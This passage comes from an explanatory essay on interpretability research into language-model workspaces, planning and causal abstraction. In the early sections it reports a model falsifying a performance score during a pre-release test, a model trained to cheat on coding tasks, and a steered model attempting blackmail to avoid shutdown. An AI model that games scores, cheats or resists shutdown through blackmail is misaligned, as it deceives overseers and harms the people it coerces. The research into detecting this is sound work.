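In another experiment, the researchers made the model begin its reply by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, such as cheap food over animal welfare. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared in the reading, far more strongly than in the base model or when the model was made to state a factual error. The researchers call this an internal objection. Yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given, so the objection, if it was one, had little influence on what the model did.

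They are more tentative about another result. When they told the finished model not to think about something, "damn" appeared in 82 per cent of trials, against 30 per cent for the base model, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent, against 17 per cent. The finished model failed in nearly every trial, which left hardly any successes for comparison, so these words may be a response to the instruction itself rather than a sign that the model noticed its failure.

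### An intention or a description

In a test before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "realistic" in the sentence where the model settled on the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the lens reveals the model's intentions here.

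The word "manipulation" doesn't show that. It is the ordinary name for what the model was doing, and a model reading about someone else's falsified scores might well represent the same word. At most, the word suggests the model had classified its act correctly. That matters for safety, because a model that represents its edit as manipulation is less likely to have made an innocent mistake. But someone can know an act is manipulation without doing it for that reason, just as someone can foresee a side effect without aiming at it.

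"Realistic" is a better candidate for an intention, because it may describe how the false numbers were supposed to look before the model had written them. Gurnee and colleagues say only that it likely indicates an intent to make the data plausible. They read the words here but didn't edit them. A researcher could remove "realistic" and see whether the model writes less believable numbers, then remove "manipulation" and see whether it still falsifies the score. As a control, the researcher could give the same model a log of another agent making the same edit. If both words appear just as strongly, their presence alone can't distinguish falsifying the score from reading about it.

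Another reason for caution comes from a model that Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. On an ordinary request to write a credit-card checker, the reading taken at the start of its reply included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues call this a representation of deceptive intent. But the words already appeared when the model had trained only on documents describing such cheating, before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They may therefore reflect the subject of those documents rather than an intent to deceive.

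Anthropic edited the readings in a related test, where an assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Before the edit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed those words and others like them, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This suggests that recognising the test had helped restrain it. But the edit also reduced how often the model wrote that it was being tested, from 71 to 3 per cent of runs. The model might therefore have attempted blackmail because it no longer wrote this down, which would otherwise have influenced the rest of its reasoning.

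### A set of thoughts or a stream

That last objection comes from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They all consider the findings important but disagree about exactly what Anthropic has found.

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, are the most enthusiastic. They call the result a landmark in consciousness research, but in an early draft they asked for evidence of ignition. Ignition means that, in people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either enters the workspace fully or fades away, with little in between. Gurnee and colleagues responded by blending two country names into one input in varying proportions. Activation in the early layers reflected the proportions, but from about the layer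 where meaningful readings begin, it was close to the activation for one country or the other. The same pattern appeared in a measurement that didn't use the lens, so the change at that depth probably comes from the network rather than the lens.

Dehaene and Naccache also point out that a brain's workspace sustains its contents through loops, while a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a long stack of layers can substitute for a loop for a limited number of steps. To continue beyond that, a model has to write something down and read it back.

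For our question, it matters more whether the contents form a connected line of thought. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, separate three claims. The first is that a model has a set of representations it can report and reason with. The second is that these representations form a single stream, in which present contents influence what enters next. The third is that this stream is a workspace in the theory's full sense, meaning that it connects specialised modules.

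They find strong evidence for the set and only suggestive evidence for the stream. Probably the best sign of a stream is that, as the model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Some attention heads also seem to specialise in carrying workspace contents between tokens. When the researchers disabled the top 1 per cent of these heads, 67 per cent of the leading words in the reading remained at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86 per cent when they disabled random heads. Butlin and colleagues reply that such heads might carry only fragments of the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues accept that they don't yet know what lets a representation into the workspace.

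### Replications on open models

Nanda and two of his students built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from only 25 texts. He says they replicated the core claims, and he finds the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling, but their results varied by task. They could both read and swap concepts in tasks in several languages. Controlling the contents on request worked moderately well, and swaps in the naming task had a weak effect.

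In Qwen, swapping the final answer on two-step questions always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. We would expect this if the directions for France and Paris overlap, an explanation that Anthropic's comparison of layers had ruled out for Claude. The rhyme and arithmetic results did not replicate. Nanda suggests the cause may be his team's mistakes, overly easy questions, or a weaker model. For now, the evidence for silent step-by-step reasoning is much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

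Results on smaller models are mixed. *J-Space* applied a ready-made lens to Gemma 3 4B and found "spiders" at the top of the reading on a similar question about webs, but didn't try a swap. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, even after the post's author refitted the lens on 150 sequences. Gurnee and colleagues also found their lens worse at predicting the next token, which they don't consider a fault, but the post reports that it also did worse on the kind of task where it should do better. GPT-2, released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, and nobody knows how large a model must be to develop a workspace.

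### What can be said and what is thought

Gurnee and colleagues chose these directions for their effects on output, so they may have found what a model is ready to say rather than what it is thinking. In Butlin and colleagues' version of this worry, a method that selects influential directions will find directions with wide influence, even if they have nothing else in common. This worry resembles the circularity objection to probes.

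The swaps answer part of this worry. If the "Spanish" direction only pushed the model towards certain words, it would be odd for swapping it to change the author the model named but not the next Spanish sentence. An experiment inspired by Dehaene and Naccache's comments gives stronger evidence. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was asked to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early part of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. The model therefore needed this direction to avoid saying "France", even though the lens had picked it out because it makes the model more likely to say the word.

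Gurnee and colleagues also tested the connection by training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which drew on ethical principles. If a model reasons silently with what it is ready to say, this training should change what it does when nobody interrupts. On a test of whether it would admit to having invented a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Nanda thinks other theories of how models work could have predicted the benefit of the training. The effect of removing those directions is more specific to this theory.

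These replies support the claim that models think with some of what they can say, but they don't rule out that models also think with other things. The lens has one direction for each token, so it shows "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". To get round this, the researchers averaged the activations that come just before a longer word and used the result as that word's direction. Replacing Tchaikovsky's direction with Beethoven's changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. The researchers also trained a version of the lens that produces short phrases, and on the blackmail test it gave "personal leverage over him". But this version takes more computation and needs two more trained models.

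Even with longer words, a reading is the kind of list that Chalmers found incomplete, because it doesn't show how its concepts combine. Gurnee and colleagues expect that models structure these concepts in some way that the lens can't detect. They also warn that a harmful habit could become so well practised that it bypasses the workspace, as line-breaking does. A reading with nothing suspicious in it is therefore not enough to conclude that the model isn't doing anything harmful.

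## Identifying planning and search as procedures

Planning is the best test case for claims about what a model is doing. Programmers have written planning programs for decades, so we know roughly which steps to look for.

When a chess program plans, it proposes several moves, works out what each would lead to, compares the results and plays the move with the best one. A program that plays a memorised move has no results to compare. If a network is planning in this way, making one of the results it compares worse should sometimes change its move.

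Not all researchers require every step before they call something planning. Studies of language models usually look for a single word the model is working towards, while studies of game-playing networks look for a whole series of moves.

### A predictable future is not a plan

Suppose a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict what it will write ten numbers from now, but the model has no plan and only needs to add two each time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this example against earlier studies that took a decodable future word as evidence of planning. They say a model is planning only if it has a representation of a later word that meets two conditions:

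- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word later on.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is", the only word in between, whatever the capital was.

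The two conditions distinguish representing a goal from reasoning towards it. A model can represent the word it will end on without that representation affecting any of the words it writes before it.

Hanna and Ameisen based their conditions on an experiment that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. Lindsey's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

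When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the next line ended in "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed to fit. The "rabbit" features had also helped produce the word "like" by strengthening features for comparisons. Suppressing them at any other token had no effect.

The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70 per cent of cases, the next line ended with the corresponding word, even where it didn't rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One line that should have ended in "rabbit" ended in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

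This is good evidence for both kinds of planning, but weaker evidence that Haiku compares options. Haiku had two candidates active at once, and suppressing one led it to use the other. However, the sound of "grab it" and the mention of a carrot could explain how strongly both were active. The experiment didn't test whether their strength also depended on how good a line each would allow.

### Preparing for a single word

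Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same abilities in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model only has to choose the right article for the noun it will write next. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an".

Because "a" is much more common in English, the cases that call for "an" are the informative ones. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models got some of these cases right, and only the 14B model got more than 80 per cent right.

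In a similar task, the prompt said there were five dogs but four had left, and the model had to continue from "Now there". Models smaller than 14B could produce the right number when they reached it, but they didn't use it to choose the verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

To see how the models chose, the researchers used transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's feed-forward blocks with a small number of interpretable features. At the word "is", they found active features for "accountant". These strengthened other features for writing "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had got right. Multiplying such features by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong, even for the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on cases that called for "a".

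The "accountant" features may promote "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing those features while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the effect must normally pass through other features. The model may also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but they argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1" in the sentence about the dogs. Even so, the model is planning only one word ahead.

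### Preparing for a rhyme

Couplets require models to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14B model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

In the larger models, the researchers could trace how this worked. The model shows little sign of a plan when it starts the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal the line is about to end make the model attend to the end of the first line. It picks up the rhyme sound there, such as "-ayed", which makes words like "laid" more likely.

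The researchers next steered the models by editing the sound features at the end of the first line to point to a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from second lines written with steering and had the steered model finish them. It produced the new rhyme no more often from these lines than from lines written without steering, so although steering had changed the words before the rhyme, the changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

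This test could miss some preparation, because many words share a sound and almost any line can end in one of them, while few lines can end in "rabbit". In a minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific word, such as "night". Steering with these features on the openings of children's stories sometimes produced a whole phrase that fit, such as "in the night". So the 14B model passes both conditions for "an", but on couplets even it shows clear evidence only of forward planning.

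### Planning or improvising

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, propose a definition that software can largely check. The most likely outputs from a planning feature's direction must include a word that the model will write later. Subtracting the feature early on must then change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the later word, and remove that word from the text.

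This definition is stricter than Hanna and Ameisen's about the next token, which has to change. It is looser about the tokens in between, which also have to change but don't have to set up anything later. If subtracting a feature makes the model change the subject, the later word and the words leading up to it will both disappear.

Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature points to a later word but affects the text only immediately before that word. They label a case "can't say" when the word was already in the prompt or the subtraction produced nonsense.

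Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of its features met the definition. Features for sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined only when the model reached the last word. Gemma therefore arrived at one of Haiku's two candidates without any sign of planning, so a successful rhyme is weak evidence that a model planned it.

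On programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which Python numbers as 1. Just before it wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature pointed to the "1" that it would write eight tokens later. Subtracting the feature made it close the bracket instead, without specifying what to sort by. But the task called for sorting by the second item, so the feature may represent that requirement rather than a token the model plans to write.

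### Where the rhyme is stored

A model could store the rhyme at the line break, as Haiku seems to, or look back at the first line when it needs the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested these possibilities in 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyming word much better than probes at the tokens after the break. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

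They then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The table shows how often patching every layer produced the other poem's rhyme.

| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the line break had a large effect in only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B. The effect was 67 per cent in that model and 7 per cent or less in every other. The experiment used only five pairs of poems, but that difference is very large. Around layer 30 of 62 in Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

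Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also carry information about the rhyme at the line break, but they don't seem to use it. This may help explain why Nanda's team couldn't reproduce the results of swapping rhyme words in the workspace when they tried it on a later Qwen model.

Where a model stores the rhyme doesn't determine whether it plans. It could look back at the first line and still choose its words to prepare for the rhyme, or store the rhyme at the line break without choosing its words that way. Ma and Rui measured only whether the final rhyme changed, so even for Gemma-3-27B they have shown forward planning but not backward planning.

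### Looking ahead in chess

In chess, a good move often makes sense only because of a later one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. They removed the search program and studied only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass.

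"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both sides. The knight move loses a piece for nothing unless the rook move follows.

Leela's network has a separate activation vector for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about the third move in the vector for the square where the piece would land. A probe given Leela's first move predicted where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network. Accuracy was this high partly because every puzzle had a single best line that Leela had already found.

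Interventions showed that Leela uses this information. The team made a small change to each board that altered the best move, then patched activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the squares with no special role in the puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

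One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, had an effect nearly as large in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow how particular pieces move. Blocking the ones that show what the piece could do after the third move also made Leela much less likely to find the first move.

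This is stronger than most of the evidence from couplets, because a specific later move affects the choice of an earlier one. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and say they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines. A player who remembers that a knight sacrifice on g6 sets up a mate on h4 would also represent both moves, even without comparing lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer and alternative lines of play. He found traces of moves as late as the seventh (the player's own fourth), although a probe could read that move only weakly. He also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good first moves roughly equal probability. Interfering with the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move.

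This is the best evidence of comparison in chess, because the choice between two moves depends on what would follow each of them, but it still has gaps. Search has to allow for the opponent's replies, yet patching the squares of those replies had little direct effect in either study, perhaps because the replies in these puzzles were mostly obvious. The head that carries information backwards also works mainly in certain kinds of position, especially those that lead to checkmate. Cruz concludes that he can't tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

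### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to play it, without giving the network a model of what its moves would do. The network processes each position several times before moving, and it solves more puzzles if it gets extra time at the start.

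In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this type and asked whether it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For each square, their probes could predict whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps.

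To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then edited the agent's activations so that its plan no longer included the short route and began along the long one. With edits to the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8 per cent of trials for walking and 4.1 per cent for pushing a box.

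The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was weaker because it consisted of examples. In one, the agent's plan first followed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on much harder levels. Their probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps before they happened. Editing the plan changed a box's direction as intended in 49 per cent of cases, or 82 per cent if they counted a case as a success when any of the possible alternative directions worked. When they stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. The agent therefore acts on its plans without being committed to them in Bratman's sense.

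They also looked at why the agent often walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. Its plan improved faster during these walks than at other times, and giving it six steps to think before it moved eliminated about three quarters of the early walks. The walks seem to give the agent time to plan before it makes a push that it can't undo.

But the team found no sign that the agent held several plans at once or gave each a value. They concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the best.

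### How the Sokoban network chooses a route

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's weights as well as its activations. They found that it stores its plan in particular channels, each of which is a grid of numbers covering the whole board. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds and chooses its routes as follows:

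1. **Start.** It marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes and the targets.
2. **Extend.** It lengthens these routes a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers to continue straight and turns mainly when it has to.
3. **Stop.** Negative values at walls and other obstacles prevent a route from continuing through them.
4. **Prune.** If a route runs into an obstacle, the negative value spreads back along it and erases it, which leaves room for another.
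5. **Choose.** Where two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one.
6. **Act.** Other channels read the next move from the surviving route.

The team tested several of these steps by intervening on the network. When they stopped the plan channels from carrying information between steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other channels. To test how the network chooses between routes, they built a level with two equally good ones. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both stayed active. They also strengthened the connections that extend routes, and the network solved a 40×40 level although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

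These results revise the tentative 2024 conclusion. The network holds competing routes at once and has a mechanism for choosing between them. The earlier team had looked for a single value for each plan, but the network's preferences are spread along the routes.

The network also compares routes more crudely than a textbook search program does. It doesn't appear to measure their length. It tends to take the shorter route because that one connects a box to a target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Even so, an obstacle several squares away can change which way the network pushes a box now. Its choice therefore depends on where each option leads, as we would expect of search but not of a stored response.

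This account matches parts of the network to the steps of an algorithm, and causal abstraction is a more general way to test such matches.

### What the language-model evidence lacks

Several candidates can compete without any search, just as the stronger of two reflexes can win without either depending on what would happen next. Researchers have traced how problems further along a route weaken that route in the Sokoban network, but no one has shown that a candidate rhyme such as "rabbit" becomes weaker in a language model because the line leading to it would turn out badly.

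The closest evidence about alternatives comes from Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, who trained small language models to find paths through networks of numbered points (*Internal Planning in Language Models*, 2025). Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. On short puzzles, the model's activations before it answered shared 7.6 times as much information with the unchosen correct path as with the decoy. On long puzzles, the ratio was only 1.45, and the model was also less accurate.

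The models therefore keep some information about an option they don't take. But the researchers didn't intervene on that information, so it may play no part in the choice. The two paths were also equally correct, so the task didn't require comparing them. A model that simply marked every point connected to the goal would produce the same pattern.

Part of the difference between games and language is practical. A board has a fixed set of squares, and the chess and Sokoban networks keep information about each square in a known place. Researchers can therefore list the options in advance and find where the network represents them. They can't do the same for language because a sentence can continue in far too many ways.

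Training may also affect how much a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model learning to predict text always sees the correct earlier words. If it fails to prepare for "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the mistake doesn't make the next prediction harder. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from whatever situation its bad moves create, as the Sokoban network does after pushing a box into a corner. If this explanation is right, language models trained to complete long tasks may plan much more than these couplet experiments suggest.

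To test whether the model compares possible endings, a researcher could use the carrot couplet and tell the model not to use articles or possessives in the second line. That makes "rabbit" a difficult ending, because it normally needs a word like "a" or "his" before it, while "out of habit" still works. As a control, the researcher would ban equally common words that neither ending needs. If the first ban weakens the representation of "rabbit" at the line break and the control doesn't, the model's preference depends on how it could reach each word. If the representation stays just as strong and the model gets stuck halfway through the line, it had a goal but hadn't worked out how to reach it.

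## Checking that the mapping from network to algorithm is not empty

Suppose a researcher claims that a model decides whether to use a tool by comparing the value of using it with the value of not using it. The claim requires a mapping from the network's states to the steps of that procedure, so that some activations stand for the two values and later ones stand for the result of the comparison. If the researcher can choose any mapping, almost everything, including a rock, will count as deciding.

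### Rocks and walls

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine defined by a list of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) illustrates the argument with a rock and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B.

The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because signals from its surroundings keep changing it. For the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, we can use "A" to mean any state the rock is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" to mean any state it is in during the others. The rock then goes through ABABABA, just as the machine would. The same method works, with different labels, for any machine of this kind that takes no input. John Searle similarly argued that, under the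 right interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar.

Chalmers replies that a machine's rules also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. If state C leads to state D under the rules, a system that implements the machine would have gone to D if it had been in C, even if it never was. Putnam's labels don't guarantee this, because they reproduce only a trace, the series of states from one run. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker claim on Putnam's side, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. But a trace is not enough to support a claim about deciding, because deciding depends partly on what else the system could have done.

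Chalmers then finds that his own requirement is too easy to meet. An object with a clock and a dial that stays where it is set would meet it for every machine without inputs. He therefore turns to machines with inputs, where the mapping must also hold for inputs that the system didn't receive. This still allows odd cases. For example, a device that outputs 0 whatever happens counts as implementing a machine that checks whether each input is a prime number and then outputs 0 anyway, as long as the device has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. This is because someone can label each possible record with what the prime checker would be doing at that point.

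Chalmers's solution is to require that the machine's state have several components, each mapped to a separate region of the physical system, and that the rules still hold when the components occur in new combinations. A false implementation can meet these conditions only if every part of the system records the state of all the others. With three parts, such a system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times larger. Chalmers thinks even a system this large shouldn't count as an implementation, but he leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

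### Two routes to the same answer

Interpretability researchers can test this kind of requirement directly, because they can edit a network's activations and run it again. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a mapping with two parts. One part, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the mapping covers,

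τ( Run(network with i) ) = Run( algorithm with ω(i) )

A researcher can edit the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the edit first and run the algorithm with it. Both methods must give the same result. In the simplest kind of mapping, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and no two groups share a neuron.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm checks each pair separately, then outputs "yes" if the two checks gave the same result.

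They also describe a small network that does the task with numbers. Its first layer has two units for each pair:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

Let p = h1 + h2, which is how much the first pair differs, and q = h3 + h4, which is how much the second pair differs. The remaining layers work out

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

and the answer is "yes" when y is 0. (The published weights have a plus sign before 0.99. That would give the wrong answer when both pairs differ, so it is presumably a slip.) The mapping says that the algorithm's first check is "match" when h1 and h2 are both 0, and its second check is "match" when h3 and h4 are.

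A researcher can test the mapping with an interchange intervention, a form of patching. They run the network on two inputs, here (2, 2, 5, 8) and (4, 9, 1, 1), and copy the activations of the units for one variable from the second run into the first. They then check whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

| Run | p | q | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
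|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0 | 3 | No | No (y = 0.03) |
| Second input | 5 | 0 | No | No (y = 0.05) |
| First input, with h1 and h2 from the second | 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes (y = 0) |

The third row is good evidence for the mapping because the answer to both original inputs is "no", so the network can't have produced "yes" by carrying over the answer from either run. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps, across many pairs of inputs, after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

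### A mapping that supplies the answer

Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that always gets the task right but works differently. One part records whether the first pair matches. Another works out the answer from all four items at once, and the output copies that answer. If we swap only the first part, the output doesn't change, so the algorithm's prediction fails.

But the circuit can pass if we redescribe it first. Suppose we say that the algorithm's second check is "match" whenever the circuit's two parts are both positive or both negative. This is correct in every ordinary run. But to change the first check while leaving the second alone, we have to flip both parts of the circuit, including the one that holds the final answer. The output changes as predicted, but only because following the mapping meant writing the new answer in ourselves.

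We can't ban redescription, because trained networks spread information across many neurons. In earlier work, Geiger found no separate groups of neurons for the two checks in a network trained on this task. After he and his co-authors rotated the space of activations, they found separate directions for each check, each combining several neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains that a method called distributed alignment search trains a linear map of this kind until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

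Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is an infinite one, as texts do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
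3. At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps like the one in the table, where the inserted values come from other runs. Sutter and colleagues consider its conditions reasonable. They also proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition, if we ignore a computer's rounding.

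The proof works because a number with unlimited decimal places can hold any amount of information. Since every input leaves different activations, the map can put a complete record of the input into each of its new variables. Any variable in any algorithm can then be computed from that record. A swap mixes records in a way that no ordinary run does, and the map can assign each mixture to activations that lead to the predicted answer. This amounts to a lookup table like Block's, except that it is in the mapping. It also resembles Chalmers's giant system, in which every part records everything, but with unlimited precision the system doesn't need to grow.

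### Algorithms in untrained networks

Such a mapping might exist even if no one can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps and scored them on inputs that were not used in training.

They began with the two-pairs task and a small three-layer network. With linear maps, the score for the two-step algorithm fell sharply at the third layer, which might suggest that the two checks are available only in earlier layers. But the score was nearly perfect at every layer when they used non-linear maps. The most complex map also scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50 per cent.

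They then tested four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet when the models had random weights, the algorithm fitted all four with 100 per cent accuracy using non-linear maps.

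A model with random weights has learned nothing about names or gifts, so it can't be using this algorithm in any interesting sense. These results also go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task.

One algorithm for the two-pairs task, which copies the first item unchanged and does everything else in a single step, scored only about 50 per cent with every kind of map. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples fitted over 99 per cent of them, but with 1.28 million examples it fitted no more than 55 per cent, so it could memorise a small set but not the larger one. Geiger and colleagues mention the difficulty of learning these maps as a sign of how contrived they are. That is fair for this algorithm, but the maps for the two-step algorithm and for the order of names were evidently learnable.

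### Which mappings to allow

Geiger and colleagues accept that, if we allow any mapping, a network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task, in the minimal sense that the mapping shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that all of these implementations are explanatory. We usually want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. If a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by checking each pair and comparing the results, she should also be able to solve it with arrows. A mapping that doesn't help us predict such things is a poor explanation, even if it fits every case so far.

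This keeps the definition simple, but it makes "the network implements a decision procedure" true of far too many networks to be evidence that any of them decides. Even a perfect fit isn't enough. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself, which tells us nothing. The test should be how well an algorithm fits under a restricted mapping.

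Some experimental evidence supports restricting researchers to linear maps. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs, where the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does, and answers "yes" if both checks pass. The other checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, and answers "yes" if either check passes. They trained two networks, one to use each algorithm, so they knew which algorithm was correct for each network. They then tried to fit both algorithms to both networks.

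| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Fit of that algorithm, linear map | Fit of the other algorithm, linear map | Fit of the other algorithm, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle pair, then the outer pairs | Perfect | About 65% | Perfect |
| First two pairs, then the last two | Perfect | About 75% | Almost perfect |

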